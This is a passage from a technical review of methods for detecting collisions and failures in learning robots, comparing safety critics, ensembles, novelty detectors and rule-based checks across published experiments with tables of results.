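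Shao and colleagues note that the mixture needs retraining when parts wear or the arm carries an added load. Retraining takes only a 20-second recording, so it is easy after a change of tool, but it is less practical for an arm picking from a bin, where the load changes with every grasp. The researchers propose updating the mixture continuously during operation, but this would need a safeguard against learning a long-lasting contact as normal.

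### Sensors and preparation compared

The studies that give detailed results differ widely in what they require:

| Study | Signals used | Preparation | Delay | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haddadin and colleagues | Joint torque, joint position | Accurate model; thresholds checked in contact-free motion | About 5 ms in a hard impact | No false alarms reported across the workspace |
| Mohammad and colleagues | Motor current, joint position | Model; calibration with a force sensor; thresholds set by experience | 9–58 ms | No misses in 4 contacts |
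| van Dam and colleagues | Estimated motor torque, robot position and speed | Model; filter settings; three sets of thresholds | About 160 ms | About 1% of contacts missed |
| Lim and colleagues | Motor torque, joint position | 90 minutes of free motion | Within 6 ms of a filtered torque sensor | No misses in 10 contacts |
| Dalla Libera and colleagues | Motor current, joint position, controller signals | About 11 minutes of free motion | Not measured | 4 of 4 pushes visible |
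| Shao and colleagues | Requested torque, joint position | 20 seconds of free motion; rough model | About 50 ms | 10% of contact time missed; false alarms in 7% of contact-free time |
| Song and colleagues | Joint torque, joint position and speed errors | Recorded touches in several postures, labelled with a sensor glove | 45–68 ms | 0.1–4.4% missed; 2.2–8.4% false alarms |

The detectors cannot be ranked by their delays, because a blow from a fast arm crosses a threshold much sooner than a gentle push. All of them work with signals from inside the robot, and the cheapest arm measures only joint position. Tuning is harder to avoid than external sensors, since even the mixture model, which needs no friction formula, has a threshold that someone must choose.

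Learning from free motion takes much less human work than learning from contacts, because the robot can record free motion unattended, whereas contact data require someone to touch the arm many times and label each touch. But free-motion data show only what is normal for the robot in its current condition. Of the studies in the table, van Dam and colleagues tested added loads most thoroughly, and they used a filter instead of a learned model. None of the seven studies trained a detector on one robot and tested it on another.

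### Intended contact and unplanned motion

All of van Dam and colleagues' misses occurred during trotting, the condition most like manipulation in that the robot repeatedly makes intended contact, in this case with the ground. Each footfall disturbs the force estimate, by as much as 35 N, while some of the missed contacts were below 10 N. An arm at a bin has a similar problem because it presses on objects, and sometimes on the bin floor, to grasp. A threshold high enough to exclude those forces will also miss a light blow to a person's hand.

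Engineers could raise the threshold only while the gripper is closing, but they would need to know when it closes. In all seven studies, the experimenters knew what the robot was about to do because they had programmed the motion or held the arm in a chosen posture. A policy that explores by adding random noise to its commands can reverse a joint many times a second. Friction is hardest to predict around each reversal, when the joint briefly stops, and the training data for a network trained on smooth motion would have included few reversals.

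## Training runs that count crashes, falls and resets

The arms in the bench tests followed motions that engineers had programmed. To test a detector on a robot that is still learning, researchers train the robot with and without the detector and count the failures in each case. Most well-known experiments of this kind date from 2017 to 2024. A 2026 study retested one of the methods on new tasks and got much worse results than its inventors had.

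### What to count

A failure count means little on its own, because a robot can avoid crashing by not moving. Suppose the bin arm jams 40 times in 1,000 attempts without a detector and 10 times with one, but the detector interrupts so many attempts that the arm lifts only 200 objects instead of 800. In both cases, the arm jams once for every 20 objects it lifts.

Kahn and colleagues counted crashes by speed, because a crash at 1.2 m/s has four times the energy of one at 0.6 m/s. They compared these counts with how well the robot did its task. Eysenbach and colleagues counted manual resets, in which a person has to put the robot or its objects back. Kiemel and colleagues measured the average time until a collision. Thananjeyan and colleagues divided the number of successes by the number of violations, after adding 1 to each to avoid dividing by zero. A robot with 100 successes and no violations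 gets the same score, 101, as one with 1,009 successes and 9 violations. They also published the separate counts, which are more useful when a single violation can break something expensive.

Counting failures on a real robot requires a way to detect them. Kahn and colleagues detected crashes with switches on the front of their toy car. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise when their surgical robot was touching an obstacle, so errors in that network would distort the count. The drone's count includes the pilot's takeovers, so it depends partly on how early the pilot stepped in.

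Two training runs with identical settings can also produce different counts by chance, because each starts from random network weights and explores with random actions. Researchers therefore repeated each run with different random seeds, the numbers that determine those weights and actions. They typically did so three to ten times in simulation, but only two to five times on real robots.

### Where the examples of failure come from

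A learned predictor needs examples of failure, and the most direct way to get them is to cause failures deliberately. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) crashed a small drone 11,500 times on purpose. The drone took off, flew in a random direction until it hit something, returned to its starting point and tried another direction. An accelerometer detected each impact. The program labelled images from the beginning of each flight as safe and images from the end as unsafe, and left out those in between, so nobody had to label images by hand. A network trained on these flights then steered the drone, and the crashes that still occurred supplied harder examples.

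Collecting the data took 40 hours of flying in 20 indoor environments, with a crash every 12.5 seconds on average. A battery lasted about five minutes, so the project needed at least 480 charges. Gandhi and colleagues considered the cost of a serious crash negligible because a cheap, replaceable hull protected the rotors. An industrial arm has no such hull, and researchers could not collect data on collisions with people this way.

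In the tests, the network scored how safe it was to fly straight ahead. If the score fell below a threshold, the drone stopped and turned until it rose again. The researchers made five flights in each of six indoor settings, two of which had appeared in the training data. Depending on the setting, the drone flew an average of 22 to 115 metres before it crashed or began to circle on the spot. A drone that steered by estimating distances from the same kind of image flew 3 to 26 metres. Near a glass door, this second drone flew no further than one that always went straight, while the crash-trained drone flew 28 metres. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that their network had learned to recognise glass because the drone had flown into it during training. Human pilots who saw only the camera image flew further than the crash-trained drone in four of the six settings. Even with 11,500 training examples,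 the drone was not reliable, and its flights in the network's hardest setting lasted 47 seconds on average.

Kahn and colleagues wanted far fewer and gentler crashes, so they used a cautious collision score that slowed the robots down wherever the networks disagreed. A pilot also flew the real drone six times at the start, and two of those flights ended in a crash.

Another option is to let the robot fail at an easier task first. In work by Srinivasan and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 m/s, and its safety critic learned from the falls. This stage lasted 500,000 steps, or at least 1,000 practice runs. The robot then had to learn to walk at 0.4 m/s while the critic blocked risky actions.

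Thananjeyan and colleagues caused violations on purpose. In the navigation tasks, they repeatedly sent the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In the block tasks, a simple controller guided the gripper towards the target block and added random noise near it, so the gripper was likely to topple something. They recorded 20,000 steps for the block-extraction task, but the method also performed well with 1,000. Its performance dropped sharply with fewer. If violations were as frequent in the smaller set as in the larger one, only about 18 of its 1,000 steps had one. This result is promising for physical robots, but it comes from only one simulated task.

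The later counts exclude failures that researchers cause in advance. For the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded 6,000 steps before training, and 649 of them contained a violation. A robot that trains without a detector does not need this preparation, so a comparison of total damage would have to include these early violations. Whether they matter depends on where they happen. A fall in simulation does no damage, and a slow, supervised touch on a plastic obstacle does little.

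### Slowing down when the models disagree

Kahn and colleagues ran their most detailed test in simulation. A drone had to fly forward at 0.5 m/s past a single cylinder, using a camera image of 16 by 16 pixels. Each training run had 20 rounds of 20 flights, and they repeated the run five times for each setting.

When the risk estimate left out disagreement among the drone's 50 networks, the drone reached almost the desired speed but crashed at high speed during training. When disagreement raised the estimated risk, the drone crashed less often and at lower speeds. It also learned more slowly, and at the most cautious settings it never reached the desired speed.

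A simpler possible explanation for this result is that any penalty on speed makes crashes gentler. To test this, Kahn and colleagues replaced the measured disagreement with a constant, so that the drone was equally cautious everywhere. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not make training safer, and they made the flying worse. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the drone then performed its task very badly. Increasing the penalty for collisions did not make training safer. The drone therefore benefited from slowing down in the right places, which is good evidence that the networks' disagreement contained information about danger. But the scene contained only one obstacle, and most robots cannot run 50 networks.

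The real drone and car had five networks each. The drone had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 m/s, and the researchers repeated the training five times. Accounting for disagreement between the networks substantially reduced crashes, especially fast ones, but the drone was still flying too slowly at the end of training. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the drone may have settled into a poor way of flying because it never explored alternatives, or that the networks may have overestimated the uncertainty. Five networks give only a rough estimate of uncertainty, which may have contributed.

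The car drove among obstacles at a target speed of 1.2 m/s and could crash at full speed. Each run gave it about 15 minutes of experience. When it used disagreement, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s and drove about as fast. By the end, it completed almost 70% of its attempts without a collision, whether or not it used disagreement.

The car's result comes from only two runs per setting. If there were 100 fast crashes without the method and 87 with it, the difference would be 13, but chance alone produces differences of around 14 between counts of that size. The car experiment is therefore compatible with the method having no effect.

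### Aborting when a reset looks unlikely

Eysenbach and colleagues used an ensemble to stop the robot instead of slowing it down. If the ensemble predicts that a reset would be too unlikely to succeed after the next action, the program aborts the attempt and runs the reset policy to return the robot and its objects to their starting state. If the reset policy fails a set number of times, a person has to do the reset.

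All the experiments took place in simulation. In one, an arm pushed a puck that it could knock out of reach, and in another, a running robot could leap off a cliff. The arm learned to push the puck as well as it did with standard training, but with half as many manual resets. The running robot needed about a tenth as many resets as with standard training and performed better, partly because it wasted less time in states it could not return from.

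These figures overstate the detector's contribution. Standard training used a manual reset after every attempt, so a reset policy would have avoided many of these resets even without early aborts. Changing only the detector's threshold is a better test. On the puck task, raising it to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 reduced manual resets by 33% with almost no loss of performance. In a small grid world, where a robot moves from square to square, a higher threshold reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

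The number of resets can also fall without any gain in safety. On the puck task, allowing four reset attempts instead of one cut manual resets by a further factor of 2.5 but reduced the reward by up to a quarter. If the puck is out of reach, though, extra attempts only delay the manual reset, and the robot stays stuck and learns nothing while its reset count looks better. The count also treats all accidents alike, although Eysenbach and colleagues point out that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block off the table.

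One experiment on the puck task varied the number of networks in the ensemble from 1 to 50. With a single network, the arm failed to learn the task and still needed many manual resets. Larger ensembles solved it, and adding more networks to them reduced the resets only slightly.

In the grid world, only the optimistic rule for combining the networks, which aborts when all of them give a low value, let the robot explore efficiently. With a high threshold, the pessimistic and realist rules blocked so many moves that the robot never solved the task. In the tasks with continuous motion, the choice of rule made little difference to resets or performance. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that the ensemble helped mainly because its predictions were less biased in new states. The choice of rule may also have made little difference because the networks usually agreed on whether to abort, in which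 case all three rules give the same answer.

The researchers ran each setting with five seeds and reported the median over the seeds that solved the task. In most experiments all five did, but where some failed, the published figures leave out the worst runs.

### Missed alarms and failed recoveries

A safety critic can also reject single actions. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with such a critic. In the second stage of training, it fell about 5% of the time, while a robot without a critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the failure rate was 1%.

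The critic was less suited to a task in which a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube. It had learned from 90-degree turns, and the new task required 135 degrees. With the critic, the hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but it learned to turn the cube better without one. Adjusting the threshold gives some control over this caution. In the navigation task, the robot took a long detour around the pits with a threshold of 0.05 but crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2.

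Thananjeyan and colleagues used a similar critic but handed control to a separate recovery policy when the critic's score was too high. They gave the same kind of critic to most of the methods they compared, including Srinivasan and colleagues' method, so their results mainly show which response to a high score works best. In six simulated tasks with ten repeats each, the recovery policy achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On the surgical robot, with three repeats, it achieved about three times as many.

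The quality of the recovery policy also mattered. In the two block tasks, a policy that planned its moves with a learned model of the robot's motion did much better than one that had learned its moves directly. If researchers had tested only the weaker policy, they might have attributed its weaker results to the critic.

Thananjeyan and colleagues separated the two sources of failure by checking whether the recovery policy was already in control when each violation happened. If it was, the critic had raised an alarm; otherwise, the critic had failed to detect the danger.

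| Task | Recorded steps before training | Steps with a violation | Later violations with recovery active: learned moves | Later violations with recovery active: planned moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% | 58% |
| Extracting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95% | 98% |
| Extracting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% | 27% |
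| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% | not tested |

The other two tasks, both simple navigation, had few or no violations. In both mazes and in the first block task, most violations happened after an alarm, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to prevent the violation. The researchers see this as encouraging, because such an alarm could call a person instead.

But their method counts a late alarm as a failed recovery. With the settings they used for the maze, even a perfect critic would raise the alarm at most two steps before a violation that was certain to happen. Some of the failures attributed to the recovery policy may therefore already have been unavoidable when the alarm came.

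On the surgical robot, every violation happened without an alarm. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching printed plastic obstacles, and the critic saw only a small image from an overhead camera. The critic caught most of the dangers in the simulated maze with a camera, so camera images alone do not explain the misses. Three runs on one task are too few to identify the cause. This was the only physical robot in the comparison, so the finding that detection usually works comes entirely from simulation.

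As another control, researchers could trigger the same recovery policy at random moments, as often as the real detector does, to help separate the effect of detection from that of recovery. If the robot then had almost as few accidents, most of the reduction would be due to the recovery policy. The constant penalty that Kahn and colleagues tested similarly controls for the effect of slowing down.

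### Alarms from a model of the robot's motion

A training run can also use a rule-based check. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that a learned critic may be wrong in states it has never seen, or about a policy other than the one it was trained on.

Yang and colleagues' four-legged robot switches to a recovery policy when its body is too low or tilts too far. It switches back to the learning policy only if a simplified model of its motion predicts that it would stay out of the danger region for a set number of steps under that policy. Without this test, a robot at the edge of the region would keep switching between the two policies. In simulations of four tasks, their method led to 48.6% fewer falls on average than the methods they compared it with.

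They also trained a real robot and counted fewer than five falls in 115 minutes. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) gives the results by task. The robot never fell while it learned to walk with less energy or with its feet close together. It fell four times while learning to balance on two legs, which it had already practised in simulation.

In the energy-saving task, the share of time under the recovery policy dropped from 20% to nearly zero, so by the end the robot was walking safely on its own. In the balancing task, it dropped only from about 82.5% to 67.5%. The recovery policy was in control for most of that training, so the robot had less opportunity to fall while attempting the task.

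The check uses the body's height and tilt and the positions of the legs, so it needs no map or camera, but it did need tuning. The researchers first calculated where the feet could land and still restore balance, then adjusted the danger region on the real robot while a random policy moved it. Yang also reports that they set some of the switching conditions by trial and error. This case supports what Ibarz and colleagues wrote about careful tuning, but not about a rich set of sensors.

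### Simulating ahead or estimating the risk

Kiemel and colleagues compared two ways of deciding when a network that dodges obstacles should take control of a robot arm among moving obstacles. One simulates the arm's next action and the dodging that would follow. The other estimates the risk with a second network trained on many such simulations.

They tested the detectors in three simulated scenes. In one, a space station and an asteroid circled the arm on fixed orbits. In another, balls flew at the arm from random directions. In the last, a person reached for random points without paying attention to the arm. The arm itself moved at random, which is a severe test, and the table shows the average time until a collision:

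| Detector | Orbiting objects | Thrown balls | Person reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 s | 3.3 s | 3.4 s |
| Check that the arm can brake safely | 13.9 s | 21.3 s | 31.9 s |
| Simulation 0.5 s ahead | 170 s | 64 s | 63 s |
| Simulation 2 s ahead | over 2,000 s | 160 s | 72 s |
| Simulation 3 s ahead | over 2,000 s | 116 s | 65 s |

Kiemel and Kröger had used the same braking check without moving obstacles. Here it prevented all collisions with the table and between parts of the arm, so the moving obstacles caused all the remaining collisions. Simulating the dodging worked much better than the braking check, particularly when the objects moved predictably.

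Forecasting further ahead did little to delay collisions with the person, because the simulated person and the actual one reached for different points. When the researchers made the person's movements predictable, a two-second forecast increased the average time until a collision from 72 to more than 2,000 seconds. The weakness was in the forecast of the person's movements, and a better dodging policy would not have fixed it.

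Simulating even half a second of motion took a desktop processor more than half a second. The learned risk networks needed only 9 to 19% of the available time, so they could run on a real arm. Kiemel and colleagues used them while training the arm to reach a series of target points. With balls being thrown, and a threshold that initially replaced 15% of the actions, the trained arm had one collision every 69 seconds. A stricter threshold, which initially replaced 30%, lengthened the time between collisions to between 83 and 89 seconds, but the arm reached about a quarter fewer targets. One collision every 69 seconds is 52 an hour, which is too many to use this detector on a real arm under such conditions.

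The same risk network can give very different collision rates in different tasks, so a rate measured in one task is a poor guide to another. Near the reaching person, an arm that learned to reach target points collided every 96 to 191 seconds. An arm that learned to drop balls into moving hoops, protected by the same risk network and dodging policy, went more than 20,000 seconds between collisions. The reaching task may have brought the arm into the space where the person's hands were, and the threshold may also have contributed.

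Kiemel and colleagues also ran a trained policy on a real arm, but the space station and the asteroid were simulated. The demonstration shows that the program is fast enough and that a real arm can follow its motions, but it does not test whether the robot could locate real obstacles in time.

### A 2026 retest with a policy that no longer learns

In their master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) asked whether a safety critic can protect a policy that has already finished training. The task policy stayed fixed while the critic and the recovery policy continued to learn.

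Chen and Nan compared four versions of a simulated robot in two mazes, with three seeds and 100 episodes per seed. The first had no detector. The second used the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues. The third used a geometric rule to set the robot's velocity based on its distance to the walls. The fourth used Chen and Nan's method, which makes small corrections to an action when the critic's risk estimate is moderate and switches to a recovery policy when it is high.

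| Method | Medium maze: episodes with a collision | Large maze: episodes with a collision | Large maze: collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 58.7% | 65.3% | 18.5 |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | 40.7% | 69.0% | 28.2 |
| Geometric rule | 39.0% | 50.3% | 7.6 |
| Chen and Nan | 29.0% | 41.3% | 10.6 |

In the large maze, the older method led to more collisions than using no detector. Chen and Nan attribute this to the method's single takeover threshold, which did not suit the more complicated corridors. The simple geometric rule beat the older method in both mazes and had the fewest collisions per episode in the large one. But the simulator supplied exact distances to the walls, which a robot with cameras would have to estimate.

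The older method had a different problem when a simulated arm had to carry an object over a wall. Chen and Nan started every method from the same 150 saved situations, so none had easier starting positions than another. Without a detector, the arm succeeded in 90% of attempts but collided with something in 94%. With the older method at the threshold used in training, collisions fell to 6% of attempts, but the arm never completed the task. With a higher threshold, the arm succeeded in 92% of attempts and collided in 97%.

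The original experiments suggest a reason. When the recovery policy of Thananjeyan and colleagues took over, the program recorded the result as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. The task policy could then learn to stop proposing actions that triggered the alarm. Without this step, the robot rarely succeeded. A fixed policy cannot learn from the alarms, so it may keep proposing the same blocked action. If this explanation is right, the good results of 2020 depended partly on a policy that adapted to its detector, and they do not carry over to a robot whose training has ended.

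With Chen and Nan's method, the arm succeeded in 95% of attempts and collided in 13%. When they switched off the small corrections and left only the recovery policy, the success rate stayed the same, but the number of attempts without a collision fell from 130 to 108 out of 150. The small corrections therefore prevented some collisions that the recovery policy alone did not. However, the results for the arm come from a single training run, and Chen and Nan trained the older method themselves, for tasks its inventors had never tested it on.

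## Tests in unfamiliar surroundings

In most of the training runs, the robot learned and failed in the same kind of scene. To test a detector in unfamiliar surroundings, researchers train it in some conditions, such as one building, then run it without further training in others, such as a second building, and count its misses and false alarms. A new wall colour mainly tests for false alarms, because it changes the image without adding a hazard, while a new kind of obstacle mainly tests for misses.

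These tests bear on a dispute about whether ensembles can detect unfamiliar dangers. Kahn and colleagues argued that a single classifier may rate a new danger as safe, whereas separately trained networks are likely to give different predictions for it. The objection is that networks trained on the same data can share the same error, as in the example of the plastic sheet over the bin. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) doubted that ensembles and dropout give accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from the training data.

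### A novelty check with a cautious fallback

Richter and Roy therefore measured unfamiliarity directly. Their robot used a neural network to steer from camera images and an autoencoder to check whether that network could be trusted. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it from them. It rebuilds images similar to its training data well and most others badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the scene is new. In that case, the robot switched to a cautious way of driving that did not depend on the steering network.

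In familiar types of surroundings, the network let the robot drive 50% faster than the cautious behaviour alone. In new ones the robot lost this advantage, but it could safely collect images for further training. Richter writes in his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), that such a robot can even start with no training. Every place is unfamiliar at first, so it drives cautiously everywhere and gradually adds to the types of surroundings it can cross quickly. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) moves the check into the robot's planning and applies it to a compressed description of the scene instead of the raw image.

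A false alarm in this design slows the robot but does not end the run, so a sensitive detector is acceptable as long as driving slowly is safe.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings may drive well under a black one, but an autoencoder would still raise an alarm. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, use this example to argue that a detector should react only to new things that affect the task. It is just as important to detect familiar dangers, such as a plain wall that the robot will hit if it keeps going.

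They compared several detectors on recordings from a remote-control car. The training data were 53,018 short motions in one building, and the test data were 29,138 motions in another, with different corridor widths, floors and walls. From one camera image and 16 planned steering commands, each network predicted when the car would hit something. An ensemble called for human help if

mean predicted time − β × standard deviation < 2 seconds.

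A larger β makes the car call for help more often. The researchers varied β so they could compare the detectors at the same level of autonomy, which is the share of time the car drove without help. They assumed that every call made in time prevents the crash.

| Detector | Crashes averted at 50% autonomy | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score alone | 23.6% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Single network | 85.3% | 64.9% | 50.7% |
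| Single network plus novelty score | 81.3% | 35.5% | 7.6% |
| Ensemble | 89.6% | 75.3% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble with redrawn images | 91.4% | 76.6% | 64.0% |

The novelty score did worse than chance. A detector that called for help at random 20% of the time would avert about 20% of the crashes, more than twice as many as the novelty score did. Perhaps the view just before a crash is often a blank surface, which is easy to reconstruct. The score also could not reliably separate the buildings, because its values for the two sets of images overlapped considerably. Adding the score to the single network's prediction made that detector worse.

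The last row shows the researchers' own method. A type of autoencoder turns each unfamiliar image into several familiar-looking versions, and the ensemble rates each one. The predictions should be similar if only the floor colour is new, but they may spread out if the image contains a strange object, because the versions may replace it with different things. In simulation, this improved every detector in a building with new textures, and the uncertainty rose when a traffic cone, which was absent from the training data, appeared. On the real car, the method slightly improved the ensemble's performance at 80% autonomy and slightly worsened it at 90%.

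The plain ensemble's lead over the single network is good evidence for Kahn and colleagues' argument, especially since the methods performed almost the same on data from the training building. But the ensemble still missed a quarter of the crashes at 80% autonomy. The second building also consisted of corridors and doors, so the test provides little evidence about inputs as different from the training data as those that worried Richter and Roy.

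### Changed sensors and changed behaviour

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) tested an ensemble on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid one moving obstacle. The ensemble ran each of its five networks 20 times with dropout, and the resulting 100 predictions took 32 ms per step. The vehicle chose among 11 motions by adding up penalties for predicted risk, the variance of the predictions and the time to the goal. Unlike Kahn and colleagues, Lütjens and colleagues did not tie the penalty to speed, because slowing down can itself be dangerous, for example on a motorway.

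During training, the obstacle cooperated by moving out of the way. The researchers then interfered with the vehicle's observations of it and compared the collisions with those of a vehicle that ignored uncertainty:

| Condition | Average uncertainty | Collisions compared with ignoring uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Noise added to position and velocity | 0.82 | Fewer |
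| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations missing | 1.93 | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

The uncertainty rose in all four new conditions, but the size of the rise did not predict the benefit. With missing observations, the uncertainty was more than five times as high as in training, yet the number of collisions was about the same.

All of these changes affected what the vehicle could observe. When the researchers instead made the obstacle uncooperative, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that the networks may have had no sign of anything new, because cooperative obstacles also move in a straight line while they are far away, and that dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty. Their claim that the vehicle cautiously avoids pedestrians who behave in ways not seen in training therefore goes beyond their results.

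*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports a similar pattern for world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. The ensemble's disagreement rose when the lighting changed but not when a block began to respond differently to the robot's actions. This happened both because the networks shared their image processing, training data and structure, and because the predictor discarded the information in the block's response that would have revealed the change. A more varied ensemble could help with the shared structure and data but could not restore the discarded information.

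At the bin, such a detector might raise an alarm when someone replaces a lamp but not when the objects become heavier. A momentum observer would do the opposite, because it responds to weight and not to light.

Disagreement can still be informative when the dynamics stay the same. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduces a published world model for robots and finds that disagreement was higher in rollouts where the predictions went wrong. Even among predictions the same number of steps ahead, the correlation was at least 0.58. For predictions one step ahead it was 0.995, though across only 20 rollouts. Disagreement ranked the errors correctly but did not give their size. A correct ranking is enough for a threshold set from held-out runs, provided that the scale does not shift in new surroundings.

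### Familiar dangers in new places

A robot may also meet a danger it knows in an arrangement it has never seen. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied this with two simple computer games in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. In the first, a program moved through a five-by-five grid to reach a goal without stepping on a lava square. In a harder version, it could see only the squares around it and had to uncover the rest.

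Even after training on 1,000 layouts, a standard learning program stepped on the lava in some new ones. Two additions made this significantly rarer. One averaged the values that nine separately trained networks gave to each move. The other was a blocking classifier, a learned risk predictor that rejects any move whose estimated risk is above a threshold and then tests the next best move. With more than 100 training layouts, however, the program with the classifier reached the goal less often than the standard program, probably because of false alarms.

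Averaging an ensemble's outputs can prevent accidents by improving the robot's choices, even without an alarm based on the networks' disagreement. In one layout that Kenton and colleagues show, one of the nine networks rated the move into the lava highest, but the average of all nine rated a safe move highest.

The other game was CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five networks on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and tested them on new ones. Neither a majority vote nor averaging significantly reduced the number of falls into the lava. The researchers suspect that timing explains the difference. In the grid, the accident happens exactly one step after the bad move, whereas in CoinRun the character lands in the lava several steps after the jump and cannot change course in the air.

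They then tested whether the ensemble could at least predict a fall, so that a person could step in. The test used 1,000 new levels and scored each prediction with a weighted sum of the mean and standard deviation of the five networks' values. For networks trained on only 10 levels, including the standard deviation clearly improved predictions of a fall on the next step. It helped less for falls within the next ten steps, and less after training on 25 levels.

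This result is less useful for safety than it seems, because one step before the lava the character is already in mid-air and an alarm comes too late. The alarm has to come before the jump, and disagreement was less helpful that far ahead.

### Counting unpredictable outcomes as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses disagreement to obtain earlier warnings. It starts with a safety filter trained inside a world model. The filter learns a recovery policy and a value that estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure from a given state. It learns both from predicted runs, so training requires no new accidents.

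A world model may wrongly predict that a dangerous situation is safe. In one example, a simulated car drives into a danger zone that is missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will jump out of the zone to a safe place, so nothing in the prediction would cause a filter trained on it to stop the car.

Seo and colleagues therefore train an ensemble to predict the next state and count any step where its members disagree too much as a failure. Training the filter carries this information back to earlier states, much as training a safety critic does, so an alarm can come several steps before the robot reaches the unpredictable state.

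They also separate disagreement from randomness. In simplified form, the measure is

model uncertainty = entropy of the pooled prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

Suppose five networks predict whether a block will fall. If each gives a 50% chance, the pooled prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 0.69, so the difference is zero. The outcome is random, but the predictions agree. If three networks give a 100% chance and two give 0%, the pooled entropy is 0.67 and each separate entropy is zero. The difference of 0.67 is due entirely to disagreement. Seo and colleagues use a variant of entropy that has an exact formula for the bell-shaped predictions of their networks.

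Setting the alarm threshold by conformal calibration on familiar runs limits false alarms but not misses. The project in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* had both valid and invalid examples to work with. Its language model sometimes proposed meaningless commands, such as picking up the table. The researchers generated 100,000 invalid examples for each skill, and the ensemble's variance was about ten times as high for these as for valid ones, so a threshold between the two was easy to find. But that threshold may not suit novelties that look nothing like the invalid examples.

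The simulated car shows when the ensemble is worth having. Its training data contained 1,000 expert runs that avoided an obstacle and a varying number of random runs, some of which hit it. The figures are balanced accuracy in telling safe from unsafe states:

| Random runs in the training data | Filter without disagreement | Filter with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
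| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without examples of failure, the ordinary filter did no better than guessing, but with 500 random runs, the ensemble no longer improved the results. Disagreement among the ensemble's models therefore partly made up for missing examples of failure.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 attempts, it failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the ordinary filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware filter. However, with the uncertainty-aware filter it ran out of time in 8% of attempts instead of 1%, and the recovery policy was in control for 38% of the steps. A version that did not separate randomness from disagreement failed slightly less often (18%), but ran out of time in 28% of attempts.

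Another version of the filter learned only from successful runs, so every failure counted as something new. It failed in 28% of attempts, compared with 20% for the filter that also learned from known failures. This again suggests that detecting novelty is a poor substitute for detecting danger, although the two work well together.

An overconfident filter can also be worse than no filter. When a policy trained on demonstrations controlled the arm, it failed in 44% of attempts without a filter and in 51% with the ordinary filter. With the uncertainty-aware filter, it failed in 15%, although 28% of attempts ran out of time.

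The researchers also used a real robot arm to pull blocks from a Jenga tower. They trained the filters on 720 runs, 90 of them failures, and then replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had each toppled the tower. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with the uncertainty-aware filter.

This is the clearest result for an ensemble on a physical robot in these tests, but it measures only misses. Every replayed sequence was bad, so a filter that always froze the arm would have scored perfectly. In a separate demonstration, a person could still extract blocks with the filter running, but Seo and colleagues do not count the false alarms. The tower's arrangement also stayed the same, so the test mainly covered unfamiliar actions.

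The paper gives only a few examples of unfamiliar surroundings. When the target block's colour changed, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the robot correctly carried on. When the scene changed drastically, the uncertainty exceeded the threshold even for the recovery policy's actions, and the robot correctly halted. The extra rule for halting is necessary because a learned recovery policy may also behave unpredictably in a strange scene.

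### Searching for gaps in a rule-based stop

Rule-based checks do not depend on training data, so a rule about distance to walls applies equally well in a new building. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) compares collision warnings for programs that follow written directions through simulated buildings. It measures the chance that a step with a collision gets a higher risk score than a step without one, so guessing gives 0.5. Risk scores taken from the programs' own outputs achieved only 0.30 to 0.67. Those based on measured distances to surfaces achieved 0.76 to 0.83 on one of the two sets of tasks. Those based on recent movements achieved 0.86 to 0.98, but only because a blocked robot kept pushing against the same obstacle, and they could not warn of the first contact.

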